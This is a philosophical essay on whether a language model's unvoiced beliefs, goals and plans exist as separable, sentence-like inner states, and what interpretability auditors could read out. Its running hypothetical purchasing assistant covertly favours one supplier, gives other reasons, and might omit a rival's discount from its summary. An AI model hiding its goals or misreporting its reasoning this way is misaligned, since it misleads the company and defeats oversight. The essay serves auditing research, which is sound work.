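# Whether a Language Model's Hidden Beliefs, Goals and Plans Take Propositional Form

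## Hidden commitments and the question of their form

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and office assistants, learn from a large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. An unvoiced commitment is a belief, goal, plan or tendency that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model has not stated. Auditors want to find such commitments before they do harm, and they now have tools that examine the numbers inside a model as well as its answers. What these tools can find depends on the form the commitments take. An auditor can hope to extract and read a belief that the model stores as something like a written statement, but a commitment that is more like a person's shyness may not be stored as a statement.

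Suppose a company uses a purchasing assistant, built on a language model, to read tender documents and recommend suppliers. Over hundreds of tenders, it recommends supplier A more often than price, quality and delivery terms can explain. When a manager asks for its reasons, it lists those same factors. The assistant might believe that A is more reliable than its rivals, or it might want A to win. Or it might merely tend to recommend A when a tender resembles the ones it met in training, without having any belief or goal about A.

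### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe part by part. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the result, and both blocks add their output to the vector they received:

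new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer the program converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each block transforms its input. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations, which include the vectors just described, are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights or adds a few new ones, and the change carries over into every later conversation.

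A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one, a researcher might run a model on a thousand texts about reliable firms and a thousand about unreliable ones, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two sets. The formula is usually linear. It combines the activation vector x with a direction d, a list of numbers of the same length, into a single score x·d, which is a weighted sum over all the units. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of d to x while the model is running and observes how the output changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists truth, sentiment, refusal and political belief among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. It also reviews newer tools that use a second language model to describe the first one's activations in words.

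A high probe score is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that information can be present in the activations without the model using it. Steering gives somewhat stronger evidence, since it can show that changing the activations along a direction changes the model's output.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, and it can be true or false. "Supplier A is cheaper" and its German translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives its general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a sentence. For example, the buyer believes that Supplier A is cheaper, a competitor fears that Supplier A is cheaper, and Supplier A's owner intends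 that Supplier A stay cheaper. Some attitudes come in degrees. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a proposition thinks it is 80% likely.

Auditors need to recover both the proposition and the attitude, as the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The concepts *kill* and *humans* may be active in a system that represents *Kill humans* or in one that represents *Don't kill humans*, so knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify the proposition. Auditors who know the proposition still don't know the attitude, since a lending system can believe that members of some group are often denied loans without having that outcome as a goal.

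*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines both desire and belief in terms of action. To desire that P is to tend to act in ways that would bring P about if one's beliefs were true. To believe that P is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Because each definition depends on the other, the auditor can't tell from an action alone which belief and desire produced it. Recommending A is consistent with believing that A is reliable and desiring punctual deliveries, but equally consistent with believing that recommendations decide contracts and desiring that A win.

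We can tell these pairs apart only by observing behavior in further situations. A model that only converses gives us little such behavior to observe, because nearly all its actions are assertions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes from this that when such a model contradicts itself, it is unclear what evidence could show which assertion reflects its belief. The purchasing assistant is easier to study because its recommendations affect how money is spent.

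### Active and standing beliefs

Philosophers call a belief occurrent while it is active and dispositional while it is inactive but available. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently when it does and only dispositionally the rest of the time.

Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. On this picture, the assistant can have a dispositional belief that A is reliable even while nobody is using the assistant. When a tender from A arrives, the weights produce activations with that content, and the belief is occurrent until the processing moves on to something else.

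Chalmers qualifies the mapping with "roughly speaking", and it is rough because the weights also dispose a model to do many things that nobody would call beliefs, such as closing the brackets it has opened, copying a name from earlier in the text, and favouring certain turns of phrase. Some dispositions are closer to character traits than to opinions. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. The weights also dispose a model to play roles. A model playing a medieval astronomer will say that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, but it need not believe this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) sets out to test whether a model is only playing a role or has taken on the role's beliefs.

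Some doubt that the network on its own has beliefs at all. Strictly speaking, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan finds it reasonable to say that this function encodes knowledge but misleading to say that it has beliefs.

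A standing commitment can also rest on text outside the weights. Instructions from the company, or notes on earlier tenders, remain in the text that the model draws on at every step, and they can sustain a preference for a whole conversation. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), a study of nine open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), found that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and use the text to work out afresh how much to rely on it. They do this crudely, and models of 8 to 12 billion weights treated a summary as equivalent to a few dozen observations whether it reported 8 or 64. If the assistant favours A because of a memo in its instructions, an auditor who searches only the weights will miss the source.

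Activations carry much besides occurrent belief. For example, while the assistant reads A's brochure, its activations may well represent that A is reliable just because that claim is in the brochure.

People can also have standing dispositions that conflict with what they actively think. A person may sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal and still often react as if they were not. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, treats these as cases where occurrent judgement and dispositional belief differ. Similarly, the assistant could represent in every tender that all suppliers deserve equal treatment and still favour A.

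### What "propositional form" can mean

The phrase "propositional form" covers three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for a weaker claim can leave the stronger ones untouched.

The weakest claim is that a that-clause describes the commitment. The assistant behaves as a system would if it believed that A is more reliable, but this implies nothing about its internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about filing dates and field goals even if nobody knows what is happening inside his head. Some philosophers hold that there is never more to belief than such a pattern of behavior. On their view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classifies as "superficialism", a belief is like extraversion,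 which need not come from any single inner state.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well such descriptions predict a model's behavior. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 questions and decisions, each framed differently. From some of the responses they inferred one number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. One degree of belief per case therefore describes a strong model's behavior rather well, at least in decisions of this kind. However, the study examined only outputs,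 and many different internal structures could produce such a good fit.

A stronger claim is that a separable state carries the content that A is more reliable. This state could be present, removed or causally active independently of other states. Deleting it would stop the assistant from preferring A on grounds of reliability but leave its views of B's prices unchanged. Content can be present without being separable in this way, as on a map, where moving a mountain farther north also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of every path to it. A model might similarly store its suppliers as positions in a space of quality and cost, so that no edit could change only A's standing.

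The strongest claim is that the state has sentence-like structure, meaning that it is built from reusable parts whose arrangement fixes the content. "A is cheaper than B" and "B is cheaper than A" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. A state can be separable without having this structure. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical organism with one inner state, alpha, that indicates P, and another, beta, that indicates P and Q together. Alpha is not part of beta, and the two have nothing in common except what they indicate. An assistant built this way would have one state for "A is reliable" and an unrelated state for "A is reliable and cheap." An auditor could remove either state, but finding one would not help find the other. Philosophers have long disputed whether belief requires sentence-like structure.

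A belief can be spread over thousands of units and still be removable. Suppose that the direction d has length one. Every unit may contribute to the score x·d, but subtracting (x·d)d from x reduces the score to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. In practice, networks represent more features than they have units by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Zhang and colleagues offer this arrangement, called superposition, as the reason why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Because the directions are only nearly perpendicular, removing one feature slightly disturbs others, so features are separable only to a degree.

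Chalmers discusses two findings that show forms such states could take. In the first, researchers found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, in a vector of perhaps 10,000 units, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's responses mentioned the bridge obsessively. This direction is a distributed state with its own effect on the output, but its content is a concept rather than a proposition. The second finding involves propositional structure. When a text links the name Greg with the country Italy, the activation vectors for the two share values in a particular subspace, and a set of probes can use the match to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The parts of this representation are reusable, and each is spread over many units. Chalmers therefore thinks one can look for propositional attitudes in a network without first assuming a language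 of thought, an inner language in which a system thinks.

A fine-tuning experiment provides a real case in which some of the three claims hold without the others. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open-weight models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one belief about the self, for example that one is incapable, but at most 1.2% of the replies contained words naming the belief. Afterwards the models chose answers expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on matters outside the training, such as how they cope with a setback or explain an event. Models trained on the "incapable" belief were also about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that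 they otherwise got right.

A that-clause describes this conduct well, but the evidence for a separable state is mixed. Adding a single direction to the activations of an untrained model reproduced part of the shift, as one would expect if one state carried the belief, but not all of it. Training on the belief that one is unlovable raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5, so it did not cleanly separate the two contents. The experiment does not test for sentence-like structure.

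### What an auditor could hope to read out

Suppose the purchasing assistant believes that A is more reliable, and a separable state carries the belief. The auditor could then hope for a sentence that names the attitude and perhaps its strength, such as "the assistant believes, with a credence of 0.8, that A is more reliable than B." The state should be active while the assistant weighs the two offers and weaken after it reads a report of A's late deliveries. Since reading a brochure can activate the same content, the auditor would also have to show that the assistant relies on that content when choosing.

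If the assistant wants A to win the contract, the auditor would look for a goal whose proposition is that A wins the contract. The assistant would keep this goal after learning of late deliveries, and might cite payment terms as a reason to recommend A anyway. The auditor might also find a plan, such as leaving B's discount out of the summary. Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Chalmers notes that probes need examples with known answers, and it is not obvious how to get those without independent information about the system's goals.

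If the assistant merely has a tilt towards A, it may contain no sentence about A for the auditor to read. The auditor could still learn which features of a tender trigger the preference, perhaps the layout or a stock phrase, and which activations those features produce. If retyping the same offers in an unfamiliar format removed the preference, the auditor could report that the assistant favours A in tenders laid out like its training examples. That report would be true and useful to the company, but the assistant can behave this way without any internal state that represents what the report says. A search that finds no hidden sentence about A therefore does not show that the assistant is impartial.

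## The case for requiring a separate, sentence-like inner state

The strictest standard an auditor could adopt comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to have an inner sentence with that meaning and to use it as a belief. By this standard, the purchasing assistant believes that supplier A is more reliable than supplier B only if it has an internal state with that meaning, built from parts that stand for A, B and the relation between them. It must also use that state when it reasons and chooses.

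### Belief as an inner sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents Fodor's theory as an equivalence, which we can write as

X believes that p ⇔ X has an inner representation S, S means that p, and S plays the role of a belief in X

Philosophers often describe this role by saying that S is in X's "belief box". A sentence is in the box because of what it does, such as serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action, not because of where it is in the head. The same sentence in the "desire box" would have different effects.

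Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had a sentence to that effect in their heads before someone raised the subject. Fodor therefore required inner sentences only for attitudes that act as causes in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". A thinker also doesn't need inner sentences for the rules it follows. People infer "P" from "P and Q" without consulting a statement of the rule.

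Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that an inner language would explain two features of thought. Thought is productive, in that a person can think about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter and so on, with no obvious limit except memory and time. A finite mind can do this if it has a finite stock of inner words and rules for combining them. Thought is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. If the two thoughts are different arrangements of the same parts, anyone able to have one can have the other. If each were a single state without parts, this connection would be a coincidence.

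The productivity argument relies on the idealisation that people can have unlimitedly many thoughts. Nobody ever has more than a finite number, so a critic can deny that the unlimited ability exists. The systematicity argument avoids this problem, but it supports only the claim that thoughts have reusable parts, which need not be parts of sentences. For example, a map that can show A north of B can also show B north of A. Logically complex thoughts are better evidence for sentences. The negation of a map is not a map, and no ordinary map expresses the thought that if A misses the deadline, either B or C will get the contract.

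### Propositional modularity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that in common-sense psychology, beliefs are semantically interpretable, functionally discrete and causally active. They call this combination of requirements propositional modularity, and they state it without mentioning sentences.

Beliefs are semantically interpretable because they have contents, which we use to predict what people will do. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains delays the train and then hears that it has snowed there will typically expect a late train. Beliefs are functionally discrete because a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that this belief depends on many others about cars, keys and refrigerators.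 They claim only that a person who has those other beliefs can gain or lose this one by itself.

They illustrate causal activity with Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She goes to the office, where she can do both. According to common sense, it is possible that only the wish to talk to her assistant moved her, even though the wish to send e-mail would have been reason enough if the assistant had been away. Inferences work in the same way. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either would show that the butler's alibi is a lie, but which one Clouseau used is a matter of fact. An auditor faces a similar question if the purchasing assistant believes both that A is cheaper and that A is more reliable, since perhaps only one of these beliefs affected a given recommendation.

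Inner sentences would satisfy all three conditions, but so would other arrangements. In the semantic networks that psychologists proposed as models of memory around 1970, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes only that proposition. A system could therefore be modular without having an inner language, which makes modularity a weaker requirement than Fodor's.

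### Two small networks

To show how a system could fail to meet even the weaker demand, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, a neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, so that "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Network A also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

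Network A evidently has the information that dogs have fur, but it is hard to say where. It has 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants added to the input of the hidden and output units. The four weights leading from the seventh input unit, for example, affect the answers to all six propositions about dogs, because only the code for dogs switches that unit on. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that each weight, bias and hidden unit helps to encode many propositions and that no part of the network represents any single one. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in an answer.

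They next trained Network B in the same way on those sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the node added for the new proposition. Networks A and B differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to that proposition. Networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists would differ again. All of them would encode the information that dogs have fur, yet they would share no feature that a theory of weights and units could describe. If human memory works like this, Ramsey and colleagues argue, then beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They leave open whether human memory does work like this.

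The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same list. A better test would have been to teach Network A the seventeenth proposition and see what changed. The input codes also complicate the claim that nothing in Network B belongs to the new proposition. The code for eggs switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which no other proposition on the list uses. Setting the eight weights that lead from those units to zero could therefore change only the answer about eggs. This is an accident of the coding, and the answer about eggs also depends on many shared weights, but it shows that propositions can be more or less separate even in a network this small.

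### Looking for discreteness in activations

Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that a network might store propositions separately in a way that casual inspection misses. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Their only answer is that critics should give some reason to expect one.

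Some critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation across a network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues object that a pattern exists only while the network is processing that input, and that the network has only one pattern at a time. People hold many beliefs at once, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, and keep them for years even when they aren't thinking about them.

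Another problem is that separate points do not require training, since a network with random weights would also give different inputs different points. How the points group together is more informative. Network A's output depends on a weighted sum of the four hidden values, so after training, all ten true propositions must lie on one side of a boundary in the space and all six false ones on the other. An analyst could see this grouping by plotting the points, though not by inspecting any single weight. But the grouping reflects a verdict that the ten true propositions share, and it does not identify the content of any one of them.

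Other critics suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain input. This matches the usual account of dispositional belief, and such a disposition does last. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so they are not separately active, and we cannot say that Clouseau's belief about the hotel was active while his belief about the train was not. This is true of Network A, but the example may be unfair. Network A gives a verdict on one proposition and stops. It never infers one thing from another, so however it stored its information, there would be no inference in which it could use one belief rather than another.

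### What changes in a large language model

A language model does draw inferences, and it has many contents active at once. Each of its activation vectors can combine many features. Researchers separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each vector by combining a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found the Golden Gate Bridge direction, the dictionary had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at a time. According to Chalmers, just under half of the entries seem interpretable. Ramsey and colleagues said that hidden order of this kind would count against their argument, though researchers have so far found mostly concepts rather than whole propositions.

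Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes work that bears on Clouseau's case. Researchers traced the steps by which another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered particular questions, and found that it reached some answers by combining separately stored facts. In such a system, one can sensibly ask which fact an inference used. Language models can also take a new fact from a prompt without any change to their weights. This answers an old complaint about networks like A, that they need retraining to learn where the keys are, while Henry can learn it from a single remark.

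The objection about duration still holds, because activations do not last from one tender to the next. The argument from Networks A and B therefore still applies to dispositional belief in a language model, at least until experiments show that changing the weights can alter one belief without altering related ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue more broadly that language models have internal representations. They draw five conditions from rival philosophical theories: a representation should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. Training counts as selection, for instance, because it retains the weights that make prediction more accurate. They cite an experiment with GPT-3, which had learned only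 from text, as evidence of mirrored structure. After seeing a few examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes, the model could match codes to shades of blue.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone proves little, because a probe might compute the board from a record of the moves in the activations. The researchers therefore edited the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

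These states come close to satisfying propositional modularity. Each has a content, such as that the piece on e4 is black, and an experimenter can change the state and see the effect on the model's moves. But the states need not resemble sentences. A grid of 64 slots, each with three possible values, could store the same information, and such a grid cannot express that either e4 or e5 is black. An auditor could therefore read propositions one at a time from Othello-GPT even though it may have no inner language.

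Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable later research, which found that Othello-GPT seems to choose its moves from the board position by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong, but they leave open whether language models have beliefs. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, and a state that does not steadily guide behaviour may not count as a belief. They also consider whether belief requires a model to mark contents as true or false and use the mark in deciding what to write. Such a mark would be the closest thing in a language model to Fodor's belief box, and researchers disagree about whether probes have found one.

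### The modern defence of inner sentences

Defenders of the language of thought have meanwhile made it easier to test. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, summarise a version that they developed with Jake Quilty-Dunn. It lists six properties typical of a language of thought:

- separate constituents
- parts that stay the same when their roles change, as "Abdel" does in "Abdel drove Louise" and "Louise drove Abdel"
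- predicates that apply to arguments to give something true or false
- logical operators such as "not" and "if"
- automatic inferences that depend on the form of thoughts
- abstract contents such as justice

A system may lack one or more of these properties and still qualify. The properties tend to occur together, so finding one makes the others more likely. Porot and Mandelbaum also allow that one mind may use several inner languages, alongside maps and images.

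Proponents' evidence comes from people and animals. In some experiments, adults take longer to reject a false conclusion if it follows from the premises, even when the experimenter tells them to judge only whether it is believable. The effect persists when they are doing another task at the same time, which suggests that even fast, automatic thought responds to logical form. Other evidence is harder to interpret. A child who sees that one of two cups is empty and reaches for the other may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", or may just be avoiding an empty cup.

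Inferring inner structure from behaviour is even harder with language models. A model is trained on vast numbers of sentences in which names swap places, so it may handle both "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" whether or not its states for the two share any parts. Porot and Mandelbaum note that a neural network could implement a language of thought, but also raise the possibility of networks that match human performance without one. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes how Paul Smolensky and other connectionists tried to explain systematicity with networks that have a combinatorial syntax but were supposed to differ from Fodor's classical picture.

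The internal evidence so far is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which models that learn in training that A is B often fail to produce B is A. A system that stored the fact as an inner sentence and could reason with it should do better, although the failure may lie in retrieving the fact rather than representing it. Other evidence favors sentence-like states. Activations for "Greg" and "Italy" share values when a text links them, which looks like two reusable parts joined into a proposition. But "Greg lives in Italy" is an easy case because a person and a country cannot exchange roles. For "A is more reliable than B", the model must also keep track of which supplier is the more reliable one.

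### Attitudes without a language of thought

Chalmers thinks the demand for an inner language is too strict. A mouse's map-like representation of places can be accurate or inaccurate, even though it isn't built like a sentence. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers counts such states as "generalized propositional attitudes", which require neither a mind nor an inner language. If people turned out to be networks not built around beliefs and desires, we would still need beliefs and desires to explain what they do.

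An assistant does not seem to need a sentence-like inner state to have a commitment. A company that overpays because its assistant represents A as more reliable than B has the same problem whether the representation is like a sentence or like a position on a map. Sentence-like structure matters more for whether an auditor can find a commitment that nobody suspected. A standard probe needs a proposition chosen in advance, and Chalmers rules out a dictionary of features with an entry for every proposition. If the assistant's states had the reusable parts that Fodor's productivity argument calls for, an auditor could read the parts for "A", "B" and "more reliable" and how they are joined, and so find a commitment that nobody had thought to test for.

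### What the strict standard would have an auditor look for

To meet the strict standard, the auditor of the purchasing assistant needs to find a separable state that keeps its content when the wording changes. The state should also keep its content across languages. This is a realistic demand because researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

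The auditor can then weaken the state and see what the assistant recommends, but Alice's case shows how the result could be misread. If the assistant also believes that A is cheaper, that belief may be enough to keep it recommending A after the auditor suppresses the belief about reliability. The suppressed belief could still have influenced the original recommendation. The auditor would have to suppress each belief separately, then both together, and also trace which of them was active in the original decision.

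The state must also function as a belief, so the assistant should rely on it in other tasks, such as deciding how much spare stock to hold in case A delivers late, and not only when repeating claims from A's brochure. To test for sentence-like structure, the auditor could swap the parts that stand for A and B and leave the rest unchanged. The assistant should then act as though B were the more reliable supplier. If the auditor had found only a single direction that raises the probability of recommending A, there would be no parts to swap.

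## Commitments that no inner state spells out

A programmer complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because opponents could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The remark was false by Fodor's standard, but looser standards would count it as true, or at least as a description of something real in the program.

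### How a program can lack the sentence

Robert Cummins notes in *Inexplicit Information* (1986) that a running program can build representations that its text lacks. The program's text might not mention the queen, but it might contain a rule that sometimes makes it a goal to bring out the highest-rated piece. Early in a game that piece is the queen, so the program would construct the goal of deploying the queen, and an observer could find that goal by looking at the right moment. Cummins assumes that this never happens and looks for other ways the program could carry the information.

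A commitment might lie in the order of operations. A fault-finding program that checks capacitors only after verifying the power supply doesn't need to store the statement that the power supply works, because reaching the capacitors already carries that information. A chess program might consider its lesser pieces first and turn to the queen only when they offer no good move. If it scores moves by their aggressiveness, few opening moves will score well, and it will turn to the queen too soon. The purchasing assistant could favour supplier A in this way if it reviewed suppliers in alphabetical order and chose the first acceptable one.

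The information might also lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist of a few turns and a parked car to look for. The directions don't state his address, and nobody could work it out without following them through the streets or on a map. If the car moves, the same directions lead somewhere else. A chess program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit by drawing out its queen. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal. The assistant might favour detailed delivery schedules, which A's sales staff happen to write. If B hired those staff, the assistant would prefer B instead.

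Finally, the program might execute the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from believing it, although this case looks more like belief. A rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch" without believing it. The chess program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it can use them as premises in its reasoning and, if it can learn, check them against evidence. It can do neither with the rule about the queen. Storing a copy of the rule on the computer's disk doesn't change this, because the software that runs the chess program reads that file and the chess program does not. Similarly, a language model's weights determine what it computes, but they are not a text that it reads.

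Cummins compares two people repairing an appliance. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that the plug needs checking. The expert just checks the plug. The novice is slower, and the two make different kinds of mistakes. An auditor can look for a similar difference in the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant reasons from a belief that A delivers on time, its preference for A should weaken when the manager explains that delivery dates don't matter for a particular contract. If it executes a rule that favours A, the preference should survive. A surviving preference isn't conclusive evidence of a rule, because the assistant might have other beliefs in A's favour.

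### Why some rules must remain unstated

Every system that follows rules must follow some of them without representing them. To apply the rule "if a supplier delivers late, lower its score", a system has to get from that rule and "B delivered late" to lowering B's score. If that step required a second represented rule, such as "when a rule's condition holds, perform its action", the system would need a third rule to apply the second, and so on without end, so it would never lower the score. At some point the system must pass from one state to the next just because of how it is built. A mental picture of the chessboard raises the same problem, because a player who has one still has to choose a move from it.

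This regress argument does not refute Fodor, who already exempted the rules of thought from his demand for inner sentences. It shows that any system has some unstated know-how, but not which of its commitments are unstated. The assistant could still explicitly represent that A is reliable and have unstated rules that operate on that representation.

Another argument is that a believer is ready to accept more things than it could store. The belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter was one example, and we can construct endless others using logic. Someone who believes that A is reliable is disposed to accept that A is reliable or B is bankrupt, that A is reliable or it is snowing in Lima, and so on for any second clause. A million known facts can be combined into about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ disjunctions of three facts, far more than the number of weights in any language model. So a model that knows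 a million facts cannot store most of what it would accept.

Representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have a stored representation of it, answer that we infer the rest when we need it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, treat what a person has stored as an experimental question. Other things being equal, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which they have to infer. This answer implies that people don't believe many things we would ordinarily say they believe. The test is hard to use on a language model because a transformer passes every token through the same layers, so a one-word answer takes about as long whether the model has stored it or inferred it.

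Representationalists also have to say which of many nearly redundant representations a believer stores, and which of them caused a given action. Schwitzgebel (2023) counts this as a problem for their view in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*. The assistant, for example, might accept that A is reliable, that A usually delivers on time, and that A seldom misses a deadline by more than a day. It made sense to ask which of Alice's two reasons for going to the office moved her, because they were clearly distinct, but the question makes less sense for contents that differ only in wording or precision.

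### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists avoid these problems by defining belief without mentioning storage. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that someone believes a proposition if and only if they are disposed to act as if it were true, given their desires, needs and circumstances. On this view, a person can believe any number of disjunctions without storing any, because they only need to be disposed to accept them.

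The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two standard objections to accounts of belief that rely on behaviour. One is that people with the same belief behave differently if their other attitudes differ. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think an umbrella will help, so we can't define the belief by the behaviour alone. The other is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide that belief.

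Later dispositionalists therefore include more than outward behaviour in their accounts of belief. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, traces the approach to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), but adds dispositions to feel and to infer. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want one, feel surprised if they find none, and be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. On this view, the Muscovite's silent disapproval is part of having the belief. *AI Wellbeing* points out that if belief partly consists of dispositions to feel, a system without consciousness can be at most a borderline believer. An auditor can set that question aside, because the assistant's inferences and recommendations affect the company whether or not it feels anything.

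Schwitzgebel argues that people can match the profile of a belief to different degrees, just as they can be more or less extraverted. One of his examples is Ben, who reads in an e-mail that a bridge on his way to work has closed. He may complain to his wife and plan another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel regards this as in-between believing, and holds that once we have listed what Ben is disposed to do, feel and infer, there is no further fact about whether he *really* believes the bridge is closed.

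Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think representationalists can explain such cases better. Ben may have stored the new belief but failed to retrieve it while half awake, so habit took over. Or he may have two contradictory beliefs, and the older one controlled his driving. On their account, a fading memory of an old friend's name is still in storage, since a hint brings it back, but it has become hard to retrieve.

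These explanations are more informative than the label "in-between" because they suggest what would change the behaviour. If Ben's problem was retrieval, a reminder at breakfast should help him. But the explanations don't show that Schwitzgebel's description is wrong, since a full list of Ben's dispositions would include his response to reminders. Similarly, suppose the assistant rates B as more reliable when a manager asks, but keeps favouring A in tenders. A dispositionalist could report when each tendency appears. A representationalist would ask whether the assistant has two conflicting states, or one state that it uses only when someone asks.

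### Belief as the best interpretation

Dennett's own view, interpretationism, starts from how we predict what things will do. We can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from the function of the heart. It is much easier to predict that a woman will board up her windows if we assume that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to protect her house. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. On his account, a system has a belief if attributing it helps to capture a pattern in the system's behaviour that we would otherwise miss.

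*AI Wellbeing* describes a simulated town whose inhabitants were programs built on a language model. One of them met every other resident, invited them to a Valentine's Day party and asked what activities they would like. Little connects these conversations except the goal of holding a party. The program included this goal in a written description it supplied to the model, but an observer could have attributed the goal correctly without seeing the description.

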